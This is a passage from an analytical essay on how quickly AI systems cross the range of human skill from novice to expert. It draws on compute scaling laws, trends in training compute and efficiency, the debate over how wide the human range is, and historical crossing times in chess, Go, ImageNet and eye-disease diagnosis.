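| Historical chess programs | 242 | 180 million | 13.7 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 1.2 billion | 15.1 |

If the 28-hour run had improved at the Connect Four slope from its first second, it would have taken 39 years. So a gap that a single run can close in one game might be too large for any single run to close in another.

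The historical rows are not directly comparable with the others, because they count the computing power that programs used to play. Computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go, but programmers were also improving their methods over the same decades, which may account for some of the gains attributed to computing power. The table's chess figure has some independent support, since the engineers who planned IBM's Deep Blue expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed.

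Thompson and colleagues found similar diminishing returns outside games. Ten times the computing power cut the error in three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. In predicting protein shapes, the same increase was associated with a gain of 6.7 points on a 100-point scale, though that estimate is based on only five systems.

### Test scores

Most professional skills have no Elo rating, so forecasters often use test scores, which can't rise above 100%. The usual approach is to convert the score into log-odds. If p is the fraction of questions a system answers correctly, then

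log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

| Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 |
| 35% | −0.62 |
| 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 98% | 3.89 |

If the log-odds rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the score follows an S-curve that is steepest at 50%. Fogelson and colleagues cite two studies that found this curve in language models' test results. They also cite *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a single scale of ability without assuming anything about the effect of compute. Positions on that scale correlated strongly with log compute.

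Suppose novices score 35% on a test and experts 65%. The gap between them is 1.24 units of log-odds, about 28% of the 4.39 units between 10% and 90%. Getting from 10% to novice level takes 1.58 units. So if log compute grows steadily, a system will gain the 30 points from novice to expert in less time than it took to gain the 25 points from 10% to novice level.

This makes a fast crossing look likely, but that depends on where the experts score. If novices score 90% and experts 98%, the gap is only 8 points but covers 1.69 units, so it takes longer to cross than the gap from 35% to 65%. Correcting for guessing also changes the size of a gap. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25%, so scores of 35% and 65% become about 13% and 53% after the correction. Measured in the same units, the gap between them is then about 46% of the distance from 10% to 90%, instead of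 28%.

An S-curve of a slightly different shape also follows from a simple model of mistakes. Suppose an answer takes T steps, and the system gets each step right with probability e^(−L). L is the part of its prediction error that training can remove. If the steps are independent, then

accuracy = e^(−LT)

When LT is 1, the score is 37%. Halving L raises it to 61%, and further halvings raise it to 78% and 88%. According to Fogelson and colleagues, each halving takes about 90 times the training compute under a widely used scaling law for language models. Going from 37% to 61%, which covers most of the range in the example, would therefore take about 90 times the compute if nothing else improved.

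The same model of mistakes explains why some measures keep rising after test scores flatten. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles the length of task it can complete at that success rate. The same improvement may raise its score on a short test by only a point or two. Chess engines' ratings can likewise keep rising long after their win rate against people can no longer increase.

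### How quickly compute and efficiency are growing

The six-month doubling in the example is close to the recent trend. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold annual growth means doubling every 5.2 months, and at that rate a 100,000-fold increase takes 7.2 years.

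Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance, which increases effective compute and shortens the wait. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which drew on 231 models, found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running models to estimate a gain of about threefold per year.

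Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A literature search for the essay found published uncertainty ranges that together span 1.1 to 300 times a year. The rate is hard to measure because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and tests become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend on them.

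| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 7.2 |
| 2× | 10× | 5.0 |
| 3× | 15× | 4.3 |
| 10× | 50× | 2.9 |
| 50× | 250× | 2.1 |

The answer therefore varies by a factor of more than two, depending on the efficiency assumed. The figures are for language models, so they don't measure how quickly methods improve in any particular field.

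Multiplying the two growth rates also assumes they are independent, and they may not be. Some improvements help large models more than small ones. In an experiment the essay describes, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a budget of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If such improvements are typical, part of the measured gain in efficiency came from scaling up, and efficiency gains would shrink if scaling slowed.

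Better training data may account for much of the rest. Developers now filter their data heavily and train small models to copy larger ones. One early copy kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Copying reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing skill, but it requires a stronger model to copy, so it helps less in building the first system to overtake the experts.

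Growth in training compute may also slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, whose length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year. Leading companies' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects their growth to follow total production more closely once that share is large. If training compute grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year, a 100,000-fold increase would take 12.6 years without better methods, or 3.6 years if efficiency still improved tenfold a year.

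Progress has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training gained 6 points a year. The steady rise is consistent with the logarithmic pattern, but a scaling law fitted to the older models would have underestimated later progress. According to the newsletter essay, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

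### Does reinforcement learning level off?

Much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time measuring its returns, mostly on mathematics. They describe a run with the formula

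R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate on problems held back from training, and R₀ is its starting value. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute at which R has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. When fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, the curve closely predicted the second half.

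On this evidence, a given training run levels off, but engineers can raise the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Many other changes to the training method only affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Some methods that did better with little compute did worse with more, so early results are a poor guide to which method will end up performing best.

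Steady gains over a small range of compute may not show whether performance is about to level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in log compute to the early results, and the two were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for tests of programming and planning than for mathematics.

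The gain from additional reinforcement learning compute also depends on a model's earlier training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the success rate on puzzles of medium difficulty by a roughly constant amount, which was larger for models that had first been trained on more human games. The same pattern appeared in a mathematics test with a one-billion-parameter model. A developer who gets poor returns from reinforcement learning may therefore be able to improve them by going back and training the model to imitate more human data first.

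The best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Large developers have also moved toward more reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between two generations of reasoning models, o1 and o3, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on the imitation stage before it. Starting from DeepSeek's share, a developer could increase reinforcement learning compute about 27-fold before it matched the imitation stage. Two tenfold increases would go well past that point, and from there reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing much faster than the whole training budget.

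## How far apart are novices and experts?

A scaling law can convert a gap in skill into an amount of compute, but only after someone has measured the gap. The gap is easy to measure in chess. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, puts a beginner's rating at about 800 and a world champion's at about 2,800. With that difference in rating, the beginner would score about one point in 100,000 games. For most other skills, people have argued about the width of the human range by comparing brains or professional output, and have reached opposite conclusions.

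### The argument from brain design

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a narrow range in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. He says that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from "the village idiot" to Albert Einstein. His scale starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side just after them, and continues far past Einstein.

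Yudkowsky argues from anatomy. The village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic advantage Einstein had amounted to "engine tweaks". The village idiot's brain differs far more from a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky thinks people overrate the gap between the two humans because they deal only with other humans, whereas a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. Like Ngo and colleagues, he also thinks evolution left plenty of room for improvement on the best humans.

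The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. A reader in *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, the comment thread on the blog Overcoming Bias, objected that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a mouse is also close to Einstein if sharing brain parts makes two minds close. Yudkowsky needs a measure of how much two designs differ, and a list of shared parts doesn't provide one.

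The philosopher Nick Bostrom based a forecast on this picture in a 2015 TED talk, quoted by CSER, a research centre at Cambridge. He expected AI to need many years of hard work to match a mouse, many more to match a chimpanzee, and more again to match the village idiot, but to surpass the physicist Ed Witten only "a few moments later".

To get from the brains to the forecast, one has to accept three steps:

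1. Human brains are so alike that the least and most able people are close together in design.
2. If two designs are close together, an engineer who can build the worse one needs little extra work to build the better one.
3. The field will do that work quickly.

Critics have mostly accepted the first step and disputed the second. A simpler problem is that Yudkowsky was comparing people of different natural ability, whereas a novice can become an expert with the same brain, as Einstein did in physics. The distance in brain design between a novice and an expert can therefore be zero, however long the training took. So his argument doesn't measure how much practice separates a beginner from a professional, or how much training a network would need to make up the same difference.

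### Differences in what people can do

AI Impacts looked at performance instead of anatomy and found a wide range. The physicist William Shockley reported in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Programmers supposedly differ tenfold too, though that figure is contentious. All these people were skilled enough to be in their field, so a range that included novices should be wider.

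Running shows a similar spread. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, although their bodies have nearly the same design. Some people can't do a given task at all, and AI Impacts suspects that others fall at every level between them and the champions.

The tenfold figures are weaker evidence than they look. AI Impacts doesn't know how common such differences are, or how far they reflect general ability rather than learning or other traits. Output can also exaggerate differences in skill. Suppose a scientist's output is determined by multiplying together eight abilities, such as choosing a problem, designing an experiment and writing up the result. Someone who is a third better at each will produce about ten times as much (1.33^8 ≈ 10). So a tenfold gap in papers may come from modest differences in each ability a machine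 would have to improve.

### Broken machines

Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, argued against the second step in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. An amateur whose homemade car is not quite as fast as the slowest of them might conclude that it will soon be very fast too.

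The conclusion would be wrong, because a slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank. Someone could fix it in an afternoon, since nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into it. The homemade car contains none of that work, and its builder might need two centuries of engineering to match the fast cars. Similarly, the smartest people may just be better-working copies of a design that everyone shares. As an extreme case, Grace points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, and that AI matched the performance of dead people years ago, but nobody took this to mean AI would soon overtake the living.

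Genetic mutations can produce many levels of ability from one design. Each generation adds new mutations, some harmful, and natural selection removes some of the old ones. Suppose each child has, on average, one new mutation that slightly impairs thinking, and selection removes 1% of the existing ones each generation. The average will then settle at about 100 per person, where removals equal additions. If the mutations are distributed at random, about 95% of people will carry between 80 and 120.

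These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Grace thinks the range of human ability reveals so little about how hard it is to design a better brain. The range depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm each mutation does, so it would be the same whether the design task were easy or nearly impossible. Grace's one exception is that the range would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human.

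How well the analogy fits a machine depends on why the machine is weak. Handtalk, the best Go program of 1997, needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. It was like the homemade car, because programmers had to invent new methods to get from there to AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero after three hours of training was more like the rocket car with a broken fuel tank, because its design was already complete and it only lacked practice. Grace's argument therefore shows that we can't infer AI progress from human brains, but a learned system that is still improving might still go from novice to expert quickly.

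The analogy is also harder to apply at the top of the range. A severely impaired person may have something like a broken fuel tank, but it is odd to describe a good physicist as a broken Einstein. The mutation argument implies something close to that, because according to it everyone has faults and the ablest people happen to have fewer.

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* draws a different conclusion from the same people. It treats the difference between a great physics professor and Einstein as a small change in the brain's settings, and infers that small changes can make a large difference to intelligence near genius level, at least in some designs. If so, a machine that matched the professor might need only a little tuning to match Einstein. But the essay also describes it as doubtful that doubling a transformer's training compute would have that effect, so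 its argument gives little reason to expect larger training runs alone to close the gap quickly.

### Can both sides be right?

The blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and later AI Impacts' evidence too, including its finding that machines had taken decades to cross the human range in several games. In his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he looked for an explanation that would fit both.

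He first considered harmful mutations, which could explain the spread among people, but he thought they didn't solve the main puzzle. The gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein, so he would have expected AI to spend most of its development below human level.

Perhaps people are bad at the tasks on which researchers test machines. Alexander imagined a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a building game. She can make a calculator out of blocks in the game, but it will manage only a few operations per second, however fast the computer is. A brain that evolved for swinging through trees may have to play chess in a similarly roundabout way. Beginners would then use very little of their brain's power, while masters, who often report simply seeing patterns on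 the board, would have found a way to use more. If so, the wide range of human skill at chess reveals little about intelligence in general.

Alexander gave driving as a counterexample. Recognising objects and steering around them is close to what brains evolved to do, so human drivers should all be near the top of the possible range. Yet self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

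Another possibility is that a machine's overall score averages very uneven abilities. A self-driving car had faster reflexes than any person and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or with animals on the road. Such a machine might score within the human range for years even though each of its abilities was above or below human level. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, describes a related problem with ranking all minds on a single line. A narrow AI ranks below people on that line even if it outperforms them at its own task, because it can do so few others.

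Alexander still found it surprising that the average of very good and very bad abilities falls within the human range so often. One of his readers suggested that this is a selection effect, because people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance of winning. Nobody stages one in compiling spreadsheets, where the machine would win easily, or in charming voters, where it would lose. This would explain why so many known comparisons are close, but not why machines then took so long to pull ahead in the fields where people did compare them.

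Alexander thought the best explanation was that the human range really is enormous. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and kept gaining four points a year, it would match the village idiot after twelve and a half years and Einstein after fifty, so three quarters of its development would take place inside the human range.

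The scores are invented, so Alexander turned to brain volume, which can be measured. In a sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. Chimpanzee brains measure 275 to 500. The men's brains therefore differ by up to 450 cubic centimetres, while the smallest of them is 550 to 775 larger than a chimpanzee's. Alexander calls these gaps about the same, though the human one is somewhat smaller. He also expected brain volume to understate the spread in ability, because most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without shrinking it. Brain volume is only weakly related to intelligence, and he offered the comparison only as a rough check.

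Even if the range of human ability is wide, AI could still cross it quickly. If evolution took human ability so far beyond the chimpanzee's in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. He noted that AI progress up to 2017 had not followed this pattern, since each better chess program or self-driving car took a lot more work.

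### The width depends on the unit

Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Anna Salamon suggested drawing one scale for the effort needed to design a mind and another for what that mind can accomplish. She thought the distance from chimpanzee to human is obviously much larger than the distance between two humans on the scale of design effort, because the genetic differences took far longer to evolve. The comparison is less clear on the scale of accomplishment.

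Yudkowsky granted that the scales differed, but doubted that they would diverge as much as his commenters thought. He wanted to measure whatever in the brain generates accomplishments. Two clones of Einstein would have the same ability even if one spent his life in an asylum and published nothing. He also argued that society magnifies small differences. If a virus killed enough highly intelligent people to lower the whole distribution, the next generation would still have physicists. Some of them would otherwise have managed a McDonald's, and they would grow up thinking of themselves as bright.

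The same human range can look wide or narrow on different measures:

| Unit | Size of the range | A comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chess rating | 2,000 points from beginner to world champion | About 840 points from there to the top program |
| Errors on an easy test (hypothetical) | From 10% to 2% | Only 8 points of score, but a fivefold cut in errors |
| Scientific output | Tenfold within one laboratory | The least productive are already trained scientists |
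| Brain volume | 450 cm³ in a sample of men | 550 to 775 cm³ from the smallest of them to a chimpanzee |
| Brain design | Small differences in a shared plan | Far larger differences from a chimpanzee |

The answer depends on whether one subtracts or divides, even with a single set of numbers. On Alexander's imaginary scale, the village idiot and Einstein are 150 points apart, which is 79% of the 190 points between a mouse and Einstein. The same gap is 2 of the 4.3 doublings between a mouse and Einstein, or 46%. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would predict, gives a real example. Alexander quotes values of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee by subtraction (5 units against 2) but smaller by division (threefold against fivefold).

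The tenfold difference among scientists is ambiguous in the same way. If the least productive researcher's output is 1 and the best researcher's is 10, the gap between them is nine times the gap between zero and the least productive. This is how AI Impacts can suggest that the range from mediocre to genius is many times larger than everything below it. In ratios, however, both researchers are infinitely far above zero, and the gap between them is small by comparison.

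A forecaster can get around the problem by measuring the range and the rate of progress in the same unit. Bostrom describes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows with a simple equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort, from people or machines, that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. If both stay constant, then

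crossing time = width of the range × recalcitrance / optimisation power

Halving the unit of measurement makes the range look twice as wide, but each unit of progress is then half as hard to achieve, so the time needed to cross the range doesn't change. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) calls the scale from mouse to Einstein naively human-centred and says it makes further improvement seem much harder than it is, but redrawing the scale can't by itself make improvement easier. Yudkowsky's diagram implies a fast crossing only if AI moves along his scale of brain designs at a fairly steady speed, and neither the anatomy nor the diagram is evidence that it does.

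AI Impacts suggests a more useful measure, which is how difficult it is to build a machine that performs at a given level. We can't measure this difficulty directly from brains or test scores, and the best evidence for it is how long earlier machines took to go from novice to expert performance.

### Yudkowsky's revision

Yudkowsky has since changed his estimate. In a 2023 interview, he said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, was staying near human level for longer than he had pictured. In 2025, when a user on X called the idea of a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein "completely wrong", he agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism".

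He conceded only part of the argument. He replied that the stretch in question was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that he had won a clear bet against his peers on the matter. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two models OpenAI released in 2024.

Seven per cent of 75 years is just over five years. Counting from the middle of 2024, AI would have to pass the best people by about 2030 for the crossing to take up no more than 7% of its history. A five-year crossing would fit the original diagram fairly well, because the human range would still be a small part of the whole. It would not fit Bostrom's "few moments", and it would give people years to work with machines of roughly human ability.

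The concession puzzled some readers, who had never taken the diagram as a prediction about time. They thought it showed how much room there is above Einstein, which the performance of language models doesn't affect. One critic, who had called the diagram an obvious failed prediction, accepted this reading and withdrew the criticism. Yudkowsky replied that this was unnecessary, because he had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein.

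The 2008 essay gives no dates or durations for AI, which supports the puzzled readers, but its context supports the critic. Yudkowsky writes that he often drew the diagram in lectures on the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. In his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he predicted that AI would at some point make a jump in ability over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. That prediction was about AI becoming far smarter than anything else, not specifically about the time needed to cross the human range. But anyone who combined it with the diagram would have expected a very short crossing.

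Some of Yudkowsky's defenders still expect a fast crossing. They argue that language models crossed slowly because they learn from human data, and that a different kind of AI could cross the same range much faster. Others doubt that current systems have even the village idiot's general intelligence, in which case the crossing in the diagram has not yet begun.

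## How long did machines take to cross the human range before language models?

For several tasks, AI Impacts tried to find the year machines matched human novices and the year they overtook the best people. The table gives the results for six tasks, none performed by language models. Few tasks have good records of how novices perform, so the definitions differ from row to row.

| Task | Novice level | Expert level | Years |
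|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A rating of about 800 (1957) | A higher rating than any person's (2006) | 49 |
| Draughts (checkers) | A program that beats novices (about 1956) | Six draws against the world champion (1994) | About 38 |
| Go | Play that programmers guess was better than a beginner's (before 1987) | A win over the top-ranked player (2017) | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game about running a war | A win over someone who has just learned the game (1998) | A win over a strong professional (2018) | 20 to 21 |
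| ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs | Fewer errors than the median of five untrained people (2012) | Fewer errors than one trained person (2015) | 3 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease | None, since the first system was just below specialist level (1996) | Level with eight specialists (2016) | 10 or 20 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) ends the 49-year crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2,902 and Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated person, had 2,851. People often quote 40 years instead, counting to 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats that match as the moment machines became superhuman, but the 2020 paper relies on ratings because winning a match doesn't prove that a player has the higher rating. An older AI Impacts estimate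 of roughly forty years covers only the ratings from 1,300 to 2,800. The starting point is less certain than the endpoint, because the rating of 800 comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the start of the crossing to 1956, when a program by Arthur Samuel appeared on television. Nobody knows exactly how well it played then, and starting from 1961 instead would shorten the crossing to 33 years. The crossing ends with the program Chinook, which became champion after Marion Tinsley drew six games with it and then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer.

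The StarCraft dates are even weaker. Korzekwa (2020) put the first program that could beat a new player as early as 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The crossing ends when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. AlphaStar was playing the sequel, StarCraft II, so the two dates are for different games. The comparison also depends on whether the machine is allowed to give commands faster than a person can.

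### An eye disease with two crossing times

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. Their accuracy is measured by sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly clear. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson averaged the results of 14 specialists and got a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 95%.

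The first automated system, from 1996, had a sensitivity of 88.4% and a specificity of 83.5%. It caught more disease than the specialists but raised more false alarms. Google's system of late 2016 reached 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity. The two systems are twenty years apart, though Johnson describes the interval as around ten.

The results between those dates show no steady climb to specialist level. Adding the two percentages gives a crude overall score, which is 172 for the 1996 system, 177 for the specialists and 191 for Google's system. Three other systems that Johnson lists, from 2007, 2013 and 2016, score 163, 156 and 166, all below the 1996 system. Researchers tested the systems on different sets of images, so the decline may not be real.

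This case also shows that using a neural network doesn't guarantee a fast crossing. The 1996 system was already a neural network, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis based on Convolutional Neural Network in the Russian Population*. Google's system had far better hardware, and *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases* reports that it was trained on 128,175 images.

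The 2016 date applies to one system. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders. If the crossing ends only when a typical system beats human graders, it did not end in 2016.

### How the Go dates move

Go players start at about 30 kyu, improve to 1 kyu, and then rise from 1 dan through the amateur and professional dan ranks. The first Go program dates from 1968, but *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found no record of how well it played. The paper's evidence that programs had passed beginners by 1987 is a chart of informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, and by contributors to a Go wiki. Fotland warned that the early data are poor because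 programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings. If the 1968 program already played like a beginner, programs took 49 years to cross the human range instead of a little over 30.

Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition, could play strong teenagers, of about 6 dan, with a head start of several stones. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) shows the best programs improving by a little less than one stone a year, though unevenly. The record for the smallest head start needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change over another three. One stone makes up for roughly one rank, so a program that needed 17 stones was at about 12 kyu. That is well past beginner level, which fits the guesses but doesn't establish the year programs reached beginner level.

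The end date is also uncertain. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, but they played only three games, too few to show which player was stronger. Grace points out that AlphaGo Zero later won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. If that version could have won at least 11% of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero should win at least half of its games against him. Using Lee Sedol's defeat as the end date instead would shorten the crossing by only a year, so nearly all the uncertainty is about when machines reached novice level.

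### How the ImageNet dates move

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, a program made five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to, and was counted correct if any guess matched the label. The novices in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) were five people from the organisation's staff and their friends. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81% (a 19% error rate). The neural network AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat that median, with a 15.3% error rate in 2012.

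The expert baseline comes from one person. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, tested two people they called expert annotators. One practised on 500 images and then made errors on 5.1% of 1,500 test images. The other practised on 100 and made errors on 12.0% of 258, and nearly half of those errors came from not noticing that the right category was an option. In 2015, a Microsoft network had an error rate of 4.5%, slightly lower than the better annotator's.

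The annotators averaged about one image a minute, so 500 images is roughly eight hours of practice, whereas a Go professional has trained for years. In three years on ImageNet, machines therefore crossed only the gap between someone with no practice and someone with about a day of it. A person who had trained for longer might have stayed ahead for longer.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested that in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of the researchers trained themselves on the categories, wrote a 400-page guide to the difficult distinctions and then labelled 2,000 images. They also changed the scoring to allow only one guess and accept any correct label, because about a fifth of the images have more than one valid label and allowing five guesses makes some distinctions trivial. For example, a program that sees a turtle can name all five kinds of turtle in the list.

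By this measure, the five people were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the early 2015 networks that had supposedly surpassed humans. Only the best models of 2020 were about as accurate as the best person. Half of the test images came from a newer collection assembled in the same way as the original. The people did about equally well on both halves, while the best model fell from 95.5% on the original images to 89.6% on the newer ones, below all five people.

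*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project based on AI Impacts' template, instead treated the 5.1% error rate as the level of an average person, twice that rate as a beginner's level and half of it as superhuman. By these definitions, machines crossed the human range between 2013 and 2017.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | First program, if it played like a beginner (1968) | Win over Ke Jie (2017) | 49 |
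| Go | Loses to an 11-year-old without an 11-stone head start (1997) | Win over Lee Sedol (2016) | 19 |
| ImageNet | Beats the median untrained person (2012) | Beats the less practised annotator (2013) | 1 |
| ImageNet | Beats the best of the five untrained people (2014) | Beats the better annotator (2015) | 1 |
| ImageNet | About twice the better annotator's errors (2013) | Half of those errors (2017) | 4 |
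| ImageNet | Beats the median untrained person (2012) | Matches the best of five well-trained people (2020) | 8 |

The time machines took to cross the human range depends on which people define that range. It varies by a factor of eight for ImageNet and by less than a factor of three for Go, which took at least 19 years under every definition in the table.

### Does the record refute a fast crossing?

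Chess programs spent about four decades beating steadily better players. Go programs were following the same path, and backgammon programs took about two decades. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) argued from this history that if machines usually cross the human range slowly on single tasks, a general system should also need some time to get from the least demanding jobs to AI research. Combining many skills that each improve gradually, at different times, wouldn't produce a sudden jump in overall ability.

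In games, novice-level performance has not been a reliable warning that expert performance was near. The first complete chess program, in 1957, may already have played at about novice level, but a machine champion was still decades away.

But for almost all of those decades, people wrote the programs' rules by hand, and the computers were slow. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used by chess programs grew by about 38% a year. At that pace, and at their rate of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, crossing a 2,000-point range would take 59 years. It would take about 12 if computing power grew fivefold a year, as the training compute of frontier language models does. So slower growth in computing power could account for most of the wait, though 12 years is still not "soon".

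Better methods could also have shortened the time chess programs took to cross the human range. Thompson and colleagues cite a study estimating that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Desktop hardware was therefore good enough three years before Deep Blue's victory, but the field lacked the program.

Grace also gave reasons why general AI might be different. Chess programs of the time gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, while she very roughly estimated that human brains would gain 300 points from a doubling in size. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is about 7 standard deviations. Because brain size correlates only weakly with intelligence (about one third), this becomes roughly 2 standard deviations of intelligence, which she converted into chess skill using another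 uncertain figure. The estimate is too rough to support a forecast, but if systems that think more like people also gain more from added hardware, they should cross the human range faster than the old chess programs did.

Go allows a comparison within one game. A new search method in 2006 brought programs to the level of an advanced amateur, 1 dan, but only on a small 9×9 board. No program beat a professional on the full board without a head start until AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui in 2015, 47 years after the first Go program. Five months later, a version rated almost 600 points higher beat Lee Sedol. Thompson and colleagues put the average gain since the 1970s at 84 points a year, so DeepMind made about seven years of ordinary progress in five months. (The two rating scales are not identical, so this is approximate.)

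The five months cover only the top of the human range, because Fan Hui was already a professional. They are still strong evidence that slow progress at amateur level doesn't predict slow progress at professional level. AI Impacts warns that past crossing times are less informative when progress shifts to a substantially different source.

### The wait for a better method

A weakness of this reply to Grace is that nobody could have predicted when the method would change. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, but it took 19. According to Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said in January 2016 that many researchers had expected a top player to remain unbeaten for another five or ten years, but Lee Sedol lost that March. Someone in 1987 who expected a new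 method within five years would have been just as wrong in the other direction.

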